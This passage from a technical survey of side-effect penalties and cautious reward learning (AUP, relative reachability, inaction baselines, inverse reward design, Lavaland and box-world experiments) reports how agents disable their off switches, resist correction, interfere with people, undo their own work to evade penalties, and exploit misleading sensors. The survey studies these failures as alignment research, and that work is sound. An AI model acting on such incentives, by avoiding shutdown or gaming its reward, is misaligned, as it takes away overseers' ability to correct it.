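The absolute value is useful when one of the game's assumptions fails. In the game, the message arrives whatever the agent does, so more power can only help the agent carry out the person's wishes. But Turner and colleagues note that it might not be a good idea for a real agent to maximize its power, since it could then prevent people from correcting it or move too far away for them to reach it easily. AUP's penalty for gains in power is a crude safeguard against this.

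Turner and colleagues also ran an agent without the absolute value, and it behaved exactly like the AUP agent in both of their gridworlds. This is little evidence for or against the theorem, because their formula has the opposite sign from the one in Proposition 3.3. It subtracts gains in attainable value and therefore rewards losses. An agent that maximized the reward in the proposition would have been a more informative comparison.

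The game also assumes that the agent and the person can both see everything that matters. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops this assumption and reports a result that appears to contradict the classic theorem that extra information never has negative value for a single decision maker. The inequality at the start of this section is a case of that theorem. It still holds for an agent that simply receives the true reward, but it doesn't determine how an agent should behave when its actions also affect what the person knows.

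### Later designs

Some later researchers use the penalty without interpreting it as a belief. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes a version of AUP one of five terms in an agent's objective. The others reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and doing the task. Nayebi orders the terms by importance and sets their weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the others. If the task reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, the AUP term must have more than $2B$ times the task's weight. With $B = 10$, the ratio is above 20, and interpreting it as $p/(1-p)$ would put the chance of correction at more than 95% per step. But Nayebi chooses the weight to guarantee the order of priority, and the proofs don't derive it from uncertainty about the reward.

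Nayebi's single-step version also changes what the penalty measures. It compares the expected auxiliary reward of the world before and after an action, under the agent's beliefs about the state, rather than the reward the agent could attain from there. Averaging best values creates a preference for keeping options open, but this version loses that preference unless the designer builds it into the auxiliary rewards. Nayebi does this for the off switch, with an auxiliary reward of 1 if the switch still works and 0 if it doesn't.

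*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also puts safety ahead of the task. The agent first rules out actions that would be unacceptable for the person in its care, then pursues its own objective among the rest. The paper repeats the objection that AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. Protecting these options makes some sense in the delayed-specification game, because the agent will eventually use them on the person's behalf. It makes less sense if people want to do things for themselves.

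Heitzig and Potham reject a prior over what people want, because they think people's goals change and an observer can't reliably identify them. Instead, they require every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, and treat all the goals alike. The result resembles a uniform prior, but they justify it as neutrality between goals, so the agent doesn't give a goal less weight on evidence that people rarely pursue it. They hope, as a working hypothesis, that this alone will make an agent useful as well as safe.

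## What each method compares an action with

A penalty for lost options needs a baseline state to measure the losses against. If only the robot can move things in a room, the choice of baseline makes little difference, because doing nothing leaves the room as it was. On a conveyor belt, or in a house with other people, things change even when the robot does nothing, and each possible baseline gives it a different incentive to misbehave. Worst-case planning has a related problem, because a plan's lowest value depends on which outcome counts as zero.

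### Three baselines

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines for the state $s_t$ that an agent has reached after $t$ steps.

| Baseline | What it compares $s_t$ with |
|---|---|
| Starting state | $s_0$, the state when the agent began |
| Inaction | $s_t^{(0)}$, the state after $t$ steps of doing nothing |
| Stepwise inaction | $s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action |

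In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein used a slightly different inaction baseline, the world in which nobody ever switches the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. For example, a robot parked in a hallway can block the way.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares outcomes with a "baseline value", the expected true reward if nobody deploys the agent, and calls any lower result detrimental. The agent doesn't know the true reward, so a penalty can't use this value and compares states or options instead.

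### Interference

The starting state is the simplest baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a sushi restaurant to show what is wrong with it. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

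Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. Relative reachability with a starting-state baseline counts this as a loss, although the agent didn't cause it. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away. The cruder irreversibility penalty doesn't create this incentive, but only because no plan lets the agent return to the exact starting state, so every plan receives the same penalty.

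With either inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the comparison too, so the agent pays nothing for leaving it alone.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues gave a formal definition of this problem. Take away the task reward, so that the agent receives only the caution term $r_{\text{aux}}$. A policy $\pi$ then collects

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\Big]$$

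Let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ has $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. An agent with no task could then improve its score by departing from the baseline.

In the two-state example of the meal, the food is still there in state $x_0$ and gone in $x_1$, and the next task requires these states with probabilities $F(0)$ and $F(1)$. The baseline policy lets the person eat, while the interfering policy keeps the food forever. If the future-task reward has no baseline, the two policies collect

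$$W_{\pi'} = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\lambda F(1), \qquad W_{\pi_{\text{int}}} = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\lambda\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big)$$

Interfering gains $\gamma\lambda\big(F(0) - (1-\gamma)F(1)\big)$, which is about $0.49\lambda$ if both tasks are equally likely and $\gamma = 0.99$.

With a baseline, the agent gets credit only for the smaller of $V_i(s)$ and $V_i(b)$. The food is gone in the baseline after the first step, so tasks that require it earn no credit whatever the agent does. Keeping the food therefore only delays the other task, which lowers the agent's score by $\gamma(1-\gamma)\lambda F(1)$, or about $0.005\lambda$.

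Krakovna and colleagues prove that this works in every deterministic environment, because no policy has a higher $W$ than the baseline policy. The smaller of $V_i(s)$ and $V_i(b)$ can't exceed $V_i(b)$, and an agent that follows the baseline policy is in state $b$, so it collects all of $V_i(b)$ at every step. The proof covers only the caution term, so the agent may still take the sushi if collecting food increases the task reward.

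### Chance events

The proof doesn't extend to environments with randomness. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that stands still in a room while a person walks in and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose a future task requires a whole vase, and ignore delays. The agent gets credit if the vase survives both in the room and in the comparison. If chance events in the comparison are independent of those in the room, an agent that stands still expects $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, but one that blocks the person expects $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

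Interfering with the person no longer benefits the agent if the same luck applies to both, because the expected credit is then 0.9 either way. Krakovna and colleagues want this kind of comparison so that the agent leaves the person alone in the unlucky 10% of cases and doesn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, because nobody can rerun real events with the same chance outcomes.

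Lindner and colleagues describe a further difficulty in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If walking across a room eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. The penalty doesn't distinguish damage from changes in the weather, so an agent with a high penalty weight does nothing, while one with a low weight can still do real damage. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts consequences more accurately, because it foresees more of the differences.

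Lindner and colleagues favour another idea from Armstrong and Levinstein: comparing probabilities instead of particular histories. The penalty would measure how much the agent's actions change the probability of each outcome, averaged over all outside disturbances. In the room with the vase, an agent that stands still would get no penalty, because the vase breaks with probability 0.1 both in the room and in the baseline. But an agent that blocked the person and broke the vase itself one time in ten would get no penalty either. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that used this idea.

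### Offsetting

The inaction baseline prevents interference with the sushi, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work when its task is to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will fall off the end and break, and reward the agent for taking it off the belt. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so rescuing it creates a lasting difference from the baseline, which the agent can remove by putting the vase back on the belt.

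In their version, the agent earns 50 points for the rescue and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose it also loses 1 point for every step on which the vase's state differs from the baseline. If it rescues the vase at step 3 and leaves it safe, it loses 18 points and ends with 32. If it instead puts the vase back after the rescue and the vase breaks at step 8, it loses only 5 points and ends with 45.

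A penalty that counts only permanent losses does not have this effect. It doesn't apply to the rescue, because the agent could still put the vase back and let it break, so the agent has nothing to offset. Penalties that also count delays or gains do apply to the rescue.

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive. It penalizes the agent for the rescue once, when the agent earns the reward, and from then on a safe vase is the default. *Conservative Agency* introduced this baseline, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still used it in 2025 because it doesn't penalize a single action repeatedly and doesn't penalize inaction.

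### Delayed effects

A stepwise comparison of the current states misses delayed damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing for the latest step would not have saved it, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking it.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The agent makes one prediction from the state after its action and another from the stepwise baseline, and the penalty compares the two. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later steps. If $s^{(k)}$ is the state after $k$ steps of inaction from $s$, the value of each item $x$ becomes

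$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(k)}\big)$$

A permanent loss that starts after $k$ steps counts for $\gamma^k$ of its full size. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a vase that breaks after 10 steps counts for 90%, and one that breaks after 100 steps for 37%.

A rollout can also predict damage that the agent would never let happen. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after take-off, so the penalty applies as if the agent could not prepare for the landing. They suggest instead predicting what the agent would do next under its own policy.

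Rollouts still don't cover every delayed effect. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase in the house. Suppose the attainable auxiliary value is 20 with a whole vase and 12 with a broken one, ignoring AUP's scale term. Opening the door has a penalty of 8, because the rollout predicts that the vase will break. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent can leave without closing it and get no further penalty.

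Closing the door would not remove the penalty of 8 that the agent has already received. If only losses count, closing the door adds no penalty but takes an extra step, so the agent has no reason to do it. AUP is worse because it also counts gains. Closing the door raises the predicted value from 12 to 20, which adds another penalty of 8. The agent's total penalty is therefore 16 if it protects the vase and only 8 if it lets the vase break.

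The from-the-start inaction baseline handles this case correctly. It compares the outcome with a house where the agent never opened the door, so the agent is still penalized if the vase breaks and can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would spill in the crash too.

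Lindner and colleagues note that starting the comparison earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving. They argue that the baseline should be a policy known to be safe. For the car, that policy might be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Experts could design a safe policy for each task, but this would take time and wouldn't always be possible. Lindner and colleagues conclude that penalties aren't ready for tasks that need continuous control.

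In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say instead that the baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, so that the agent isn't penalized for bad outcomes it didn't cause. This works for the sushi, which the person would eat if the agent had never existed, but less well for the car, because the agent is the driver and would cause the crash by letting go of the wheel.

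### Stepwise or from the start

Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018 and the from-the-start baseline in 2020. They changed their recommendation because of cases like the door, where people want the agent to offset its effects. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, so it should undo the effects of opening it. It took the vase off the belt because saving the vase was the task, so it should not undo that. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset in both cases.

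Krakovna and colleagues propose allowing offsetting and making the task reward protect the result of the task. In the example above, the agent would receive a reward for every step on which the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for the rescue. If it receives 3 per step and is penalized 1 for the difference from the baseline, it gains 2 for each step that it leaves the vase alone. They think this is fair to expect of designers, who only have to describe the task.

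Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it accept other side effects. Many tasks have no clear point of completion and give reward as the agent goes along. The continuing reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In the example, the agent would lose 20 in reward if it were switched off ten steps before the end.

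Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a map of what causes what in the environment. The agent would have to leave alone whatever reaching its goal causes, but could undo its other effects. It would have to leave the vase safe, since that results from the rescue, but could close the door, since opening it helped the agent reach the store and wasn't a result of getting there. This method requires a correct graph and a clear goal. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a clear goal as an open problem.

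The from-the-start baseline fails when the task is to prevent something that would otherwise happen, and the stepwise baseline fails when the agent creates a hazard while doing the task. Testers are more likely to notice the first failure, because they see the agent undo its own work, whereas a hazard may cause no harm during the test. However, the from-the-start comparison becomes harder to make over time. After a year of housework, the agent would have to estimate what the house would look like if it had done nothing all year.

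### The zero point in worst-case planning

An agent that plans with a reward posterior has no explicit baseline, but its caution still depends on a reference point. For example, the robot that gives equal probability to $c = 0$ and $c = 20$ has a feature "vase broken" with weight $-c$. The feature is 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is intact, but we could relabel it so that a broken vase counts as 0 and an intact one as −1.

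| | Short route, $c=0$ / $c=20$ | Detour, $c=0$ / $c=20$ | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken = 1, intact = 0 | 10 / −10 | 8 / 8 | Detour, 8 against −10 |
| Broken = 0, intact = −1 | 10 / 10 | 8 / 28 | Short route, 10 against 8 |

Under each reward, the two routes still differ by the same amount, so the robot has the same beliefs about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a shift in the training environment leaves the posterior of inverse reward design unchanged. A robot that maximizes the average reward still takes the detour, which remains 8 better on average, but the robot that plans for the worst case now breaks the vase.

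Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss in their appendix what happens when the features of one of two actions are all 0. That action scores 0 under every reward, so the robot chooses the other action only if it scores above 0 under every reward in the sample. The action with all-zero features therefore becomes the robot's default, much like a baseline. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so they subtract the value of a chosen reference from every score, and they tried three references.

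The first is the initial state, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. In the vase example, the vase starts intact, so the robot takes the detour under either labelling.

Another reference is the average of the feature counts from training, $\tilde\phi$. An unsure robot then tries to repeat what it did in training. If the training room had no vase, the robot again takes the detour. But if it broke a vase in training and $c = 20$ is still in its sample, the short route scores 0 under both rewards and the detour scores −2 or 18. The robot breaks the vase again, so this reference can lead it to repeat a mistake the designer didn't notice.

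Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared each trajectory with all the others, by subtracting

$$c_i = \log \int \exp\big(w_i^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi$$

for each sampled reward $w_i$. This is close to the value of the best available trajectory when one is clearly better than the rest, so the score is roughly how far a plan falls short of the best under that reward. If the robot can take the short route, take the detour or stay put, the short route scores about −18 at worst and the detour about −2.1. The robot takes the detour because the most it could regret is the longer walk.

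In their preliminary comparison, the training feature counts worked best. They think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it knew. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

The same issue arises for reward models, networks that learn to score a language model's answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that this training depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt has no effect on it. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. If each answer is judged by the lower of its two scores, B wins by 1 to 0. If the second model's scores are both raised by 10, A wins by 3 to 1, although both models still rank the answers as before. To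 address this, the paper adds a small term to the training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Other methods choose a reference answer explicitly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each score. It measures that uncertainty relative to a reference set of features, because people's choices reveal only differences. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the usual reference is the average features of answers from the fine-tuned model that training starts from. This average resembles the training feature counts in inverse reward design, and it has the same weakness if the starting model already does something harmful.

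### Beliefs in place of a baseline

In the delayed-specification game of Turner and colleagues, the baseline doesn't affect which plan is best, because the baseline term in Proposition 3.3 doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The proposition also holds if the baseline is any other fixed policy instead of doing nothing. In the future-task reward, the baseline does affect which plan is best, because it limits how much credit the agent gets for each option.

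An agent that follows the theorem can therefore take the sushi. Suppose this raises its average attainable value by $G$ and lowers the mean reward by $h$ per step, because people probably want the diner to eat. Taking the sushi pays as long as

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,G > h$$

With an average wait of 100 steps for the true reward, the agent leaves the sushi alone only if $h$ is more than about 1% of $G$. If its beliefs contain nothing about the diner's lunch, $h$ is 0 and the agent takes the sushi.

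If the agent's beliefs are right, this isn't a mistake, since the sushi might really be worth more later. A baseline is useful when the beliefs are wrong, because it makes the agent act as if whatever was going to happen anyway is acceptable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is often a good guess, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, they keep steering it towards what they want, and evolution has fitted their wants to it, as with the need for oxygen. A uniform prior over goal states leaves out this evidence, although an agent could also learn from it, as methods that infer preferences from the starting state try to do.

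Worst-case planning can also lead to interference. Suppose the robot has never seen anyone eat sushi, and its plausible rewards weight this event at either −20 or 20. If the robot measures reward relative to the initial state, where the sushi is uneaten, leaving the sushi scores −20 at worst and taking it scores 0, so the robot takes it. Measuring relative to the training feature counts gives the same result if there was no sushi in training. If the robot instead compares each action with all other trajectories, both actions score about −20 at worst, and the task reward decides between them.

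A designer could instead score the outcome of doing nothing as zero, a reference that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not try. Leaving the sushi then scores 0 and taking it scores −20 at worst, so the robot lets the person eat. But the same reference fails for the driver. Doing nothing leads to a crash that spills the coffee, so keeping it in the cup counts as a gain of $c$, which is 0 in the worst case. The robot therefore spills the coffee if doing so saves any time.

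## Gridworld experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their reference points while preparing an experiment in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, targets and lava. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and never touch lava, but its designer has forgotten that lava exists.

### Terrain the designer forgot

The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The experiment compares a literal robot, which maximizes the proxy reward, with robots that form a posterior by inverse reward design and plan for the worst plausible reward. The score is the share of runs in which a robot touches lava.

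Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment. In two of them, the robot has a ready-made indicator for each kind of terrain. One of these tests side effects, and lava has its own indicator, which is always 0 in training. The other tests reward hacking with two sensors that agree throughout training, but on the test maps one sensor registers lava as a target and the other registers it as grass.

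The two harder versions have no indicator for lava. The robot sees 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fits a linear function to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, the designer trains a classifier that labels every cell as target, dirt or grass, and assigns the rewards to the labels.

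The paper shows the shares in bar charts but gives no exact figures. With indicators, the robots that used a posterior touched lava less often than the literal robot, whether the problem was a side effect or a misleading sensor. The pattern was much the same with raw observations, although these did not mark lava as a separate kind of terrain. With a classifier, every robot did worse. A map has several lava cells, and the classifier is fairly likely to label at least one of them a target. The posterior helps less here because the robot has to estimate its uncertainty from labels that already hide the difference between lava and familiar ground.

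The score counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. The maps also contain no unfamiliar terrain that is good. The experiment therefore can't show how much useful behaviour the robot gives up.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) later tested a similar idea with neural networks. It trained 2,000 networks to predict the same rewards and treated their disagreement as uncertainty. The planner repeatedly draws $N$ of these networks and improves its policy on the $k$ networks that give the policy the lowest value. With $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, it comes close to planning for the worst case, and with $k = N$ it plans for the average.

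The experiment used a small driving grid with a two-lane road between two ditches. The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each ditch space, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but can also appear on the road in the test. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds, while the non-cautious policies almost always drove at full speed. Some of the networks had generalized the collision penalty from the ditch to the road, and the cautious planner gave weight to those networks.

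An image experiment in the same paper shows when this kind of caution weakens. The agent earns 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly, or it can ask for help and always earn 0.25. It then sees pictures of clothing. An agent that trusted a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time. The most cautious planner asked 89% of the time when it planned for one picture at a time, but only 29% when it planned for all the pictures together. Planning for one picture at a time lets it use the networks most pessimistic about each picture, much as the step-by-step rule in Lavaland can use a different reward for each hazard.

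When the networks were trained on only 1% of the 60,000 training pictures, making the planner more cautious no longer made it ask for help. The networks hadn't learned that asking is always rewarded, so they didn't identify it as the safe choice. With 10% of the pictures, making the planner more cautious again led it to ask for help. A poor model of the reward can therefore remove an agent's caution as well as exaggerate it.

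Researchers continue to develop this approach. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends it to settings where the agent may never observe some rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward where the agent is uncertain, and evaluates the agent by counting its visits to traps that give a high visible reward. On a ten-by-ten grid, this agent visited the traps less often than an ordinary deep Q-learning agent. Its average visible reward was also low, as expected for an agent that avoids these traps.

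A penalty for lost options would probably not have helped in Lavaland. Crossing lava lowers the true reward but leaves the map unchanged, so the robot can still reach everything it could before. These penalties protect against changes to the world, and researchers have tested them in worlds with things to push, break or block.

### What the penalties prevent and what they cause

In a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three measures (irreversibility, relative reachability and AUP) in three small gridworlds, with 20 random seeds for each. They scaled the hidden performance score so that the behaviour they wanted scored 1 and the behaviour they wanted to avoid scored 0.

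| World | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | 0.8 | Relative reachability and AUP score 0 | All near 1 | All near 1 |
| Vase on a belt | 0.98 | All do well | Most versions put the vase back | All do well |
| Box in the way | 0 | Relative reachability and AUP near 1, irreversibility 0 | Same | Same |

The agent without a penalty already does well in the two worlds with belts, so those worlds test whether adding a penalty causes bad behavior. Only the box world tests whether a penalty corrects bad behavior that the agent already shows. In the vase world, the exceptions are the penalties that count only permanent losses, under which the agent does not put the vase back. An agent with one version of AUP also sometimes avoided putting it back, but Krakovna and colleagues suspect that this agent had not finished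 learning.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses the box world. The route that pushes the box into the corner earns 45 by the visible reward but 35 by the hidden one, while the safe route earns 43 by both. The agent gains 2 points of visible reward by doing damage worth 10, so the safe route scores higher only if the penalty is more than 2 points larger for the corner route than for the safe route.

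Turner and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2019, with seven agents in five worlds. "Options" is the box world. In "Damage", a person walks back and forth across the agent's path. In "Correction", the agent can disable its off switch. "Offset" has a vase on a belt. In "Interference", a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone. An agent gets 1 point for completing the task and loses 2 for causing the side effect.

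| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
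| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

All six penalties prevent the damage in the first two worlds. Their results differ because of the baseline, whether the penalty counts gains, and how far ahead the agent looks. Relative reachability used an inaction baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. The table is therefore good evidence for those choices, but it doesn't show that auxiliary rewards work better than reachability.

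The agent without a model disables its off switch because it compares only one step of action with one step of inaction. Suppose the one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with $\gamma = 0.996$. Disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the agent would lose nearly all of the 250 if it kept doing nothing.

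Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the box, but the discount factor $\gamma$ mattered more. When $\gamma$ is low, auxiliary values depend heavily on nearby cells, so the agent receives a large penalty just for moving. The best $\gamma$ for the box world was about 0.996, and performance fell as $\gamma$ came closer to 1 because the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues measured how often agents interfered with the sushi and how many side effects they caused elsewhere. They added two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and may trap boxes against walls on the way. The table gives averages per episode.

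| Agent | Sushi: interference | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
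| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact agents avoid every side effect in the worlds where the calculation is possible. With the neural network, about a quarter of the damage remains when there are two boxes and a third when there are three. This is a serious weakness in the approximation because the puzzles are tiny, although the agent does far less damage than one with no extra reward. The baseline removes most of the interference with the sushi and does not change the other results.

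A penalty can also block a change that people want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent's AUP-style penalty uses random rewards and counts only losses. When an empty vat stood on the shortest path, the penalty raised the share of vats left whole from 3.8% to 99.5%.

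When a person was trapped in the vat, the agent without a penalty broke the vat on the way to its goal, which rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes. The agent with the penalty rescued the person in 0.3%. Tong and colleagues then added a term that uses the same random rewards to estimate how an action changes the person's prospects. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still left empty vats alone. The experiment usefully illustrates the objection that penalties measure the wrong party's options, although the researchers designed the world to bring out that conflict.

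### Performance under many possible true rewards

Most of these tests use a single hidden reward that the researchers wrote with a particular side effect in mind. In 2022, Turner and colleagues scored agents on a range of rewards instead. An agent acts for ten steps without knowing the true reward, then learns it and maximizes it from then on. Its delayed-specification score is the total reward from both periods.

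They compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty, on 1,000 rewards that gave each state a random value between 0 and 1. In the box world, AUP scored higher on 780 of them, with an average lead of 15.59 (about 6% of the maximum score of 250) and a median lead of 10.27. In the world with the walking person, AUP scored higher on only 493, with an average lead of 1.22 and a median of −0.03.

Turner and colleagues say they are unsure why the second world is different. The difference may arise because the agent could never keep the person in a particular place, so knocking the person out of the way loses little under most random rewards. If so, preserving options for random rewards is a poor way to protect people. The test also favoured AUP, because its auxiliary rewards came from the same distribution as the test rewards.

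The results were much clearer when the true reward gave 1 for being at the goal and subtracted 2 for the side effect. AUP led by 472 in the box world and 495 in the other. At $\gamma = 0.996$, losing 2 at every step forever adds up to a discounted total of 500, so both leads are close to the total reward lost to a permanent side effect.

Turner and colleagues also reversed the sign of this reward, so that the damage became desirable. AUP then fell behind by only 2 and 20. Ten steps of delay at 2 per step account for the loss of about 20. After the correction, an agent that has held back can still do the damage, but one that has already done it can't undo it. This asymmetry is the main argument for keeping options open, and this experiment supports it well.

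### Inferring preferences from the state of the room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to directly comparing reward learning with side-effect penalties. Its method relies on people usually having lived in a place before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still whole in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been walking around it.

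Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase would break it on half of all trips across the room, and a person who does care never would. The robot starts by treating $c = 0$ and $c = 20$ as equally likely. If the person has crossed the room five times and the vase is still whole, the robot can infer without any feedback or demonstration that $c = 20$ is $2^5 = 32$ times as likely as $c = 0$, which gives $c = 20$ a probability of about 0.97.

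Shah and colleagues call the person Alice and assume she has acted for $T$ steps, from an earlier state $s_{-T}$ to the state $s_0$ in which the robot starts. Her reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta$. The robot models her choices as

$$\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a;\theta) - V_t(s;\theta)\big)$$

Here $V_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Alice nearly always takes an action that is much better than the others, and chooses almost at random between actions of similar value. The probability of the present state is the sum over every history that could have led to it:

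$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

The robot then looks for the weights that best explain $s_0$, given a prior that favours small weights. It starts with a guess, works out which pasts are plausible under that guess, and adjusts the weights to make those pasts more likely. Shah and colleagues call this Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. To get a reward the robot can act on, they add the written reward:

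$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

In this formula $\lambda$ is the weight on the written reward $\theta_{\text{spec}}$, so a larger value makes the robot less careful. A term like this is necessary because the inferred reward usually makes $s_0$ look like the best possible state, so a robot that followed it alone would often do nothing.

They compared this robot with one that follows only the written reward and with two that have penalties. One penalty, the deviation penalty, measures how far the features have moved from their starting values. The other, relative reachability with an inaction baseline, counts only permanent losses.

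| World | Written reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apple collection | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Batteries, easy | Pass | Only at a low weight | Only at a low weight | Pass |
| Batteries, hard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Far-away vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

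In *Room with vase*, the robot has to reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. Alice went around it, so the robot infers that broken vases are bad. It also infers a slight liking for carpets, because her likely routes crossed them. Both penalties also protect the vase.

In the toy train environment, a train moves around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in place while a moving one keeps changing its position. The robot with the relative reachability penalty avoids breaking the train because the damage is irreversible. The inferring robot also avoids breaking it, because the train's position doesn't help explain the state of the room.

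In the apple collection environment, the written reward is zero everywhere. The room has three apple trees and a basket holding two apples. The basket was empty when Alice started, so the robot infers that she wants apples in it and begins to harvest them. Neither penalty gives a robot a reason to do this.

*Batteries.* The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces the batteries the robot uses. Alice began with two batteries and has used one. The true reward is for keeping the train running and being at the purple door. In the easy version, the written reward includes both. The penalties count using a battery as a side effect, so the penalized robots succeed only if the penalty's weight is small. In the hard version, the written reward includes only the door. Both penalized robots let the train stop, while the inferring robot collects the battery, waits at the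 door and delivers it when the train needs it.

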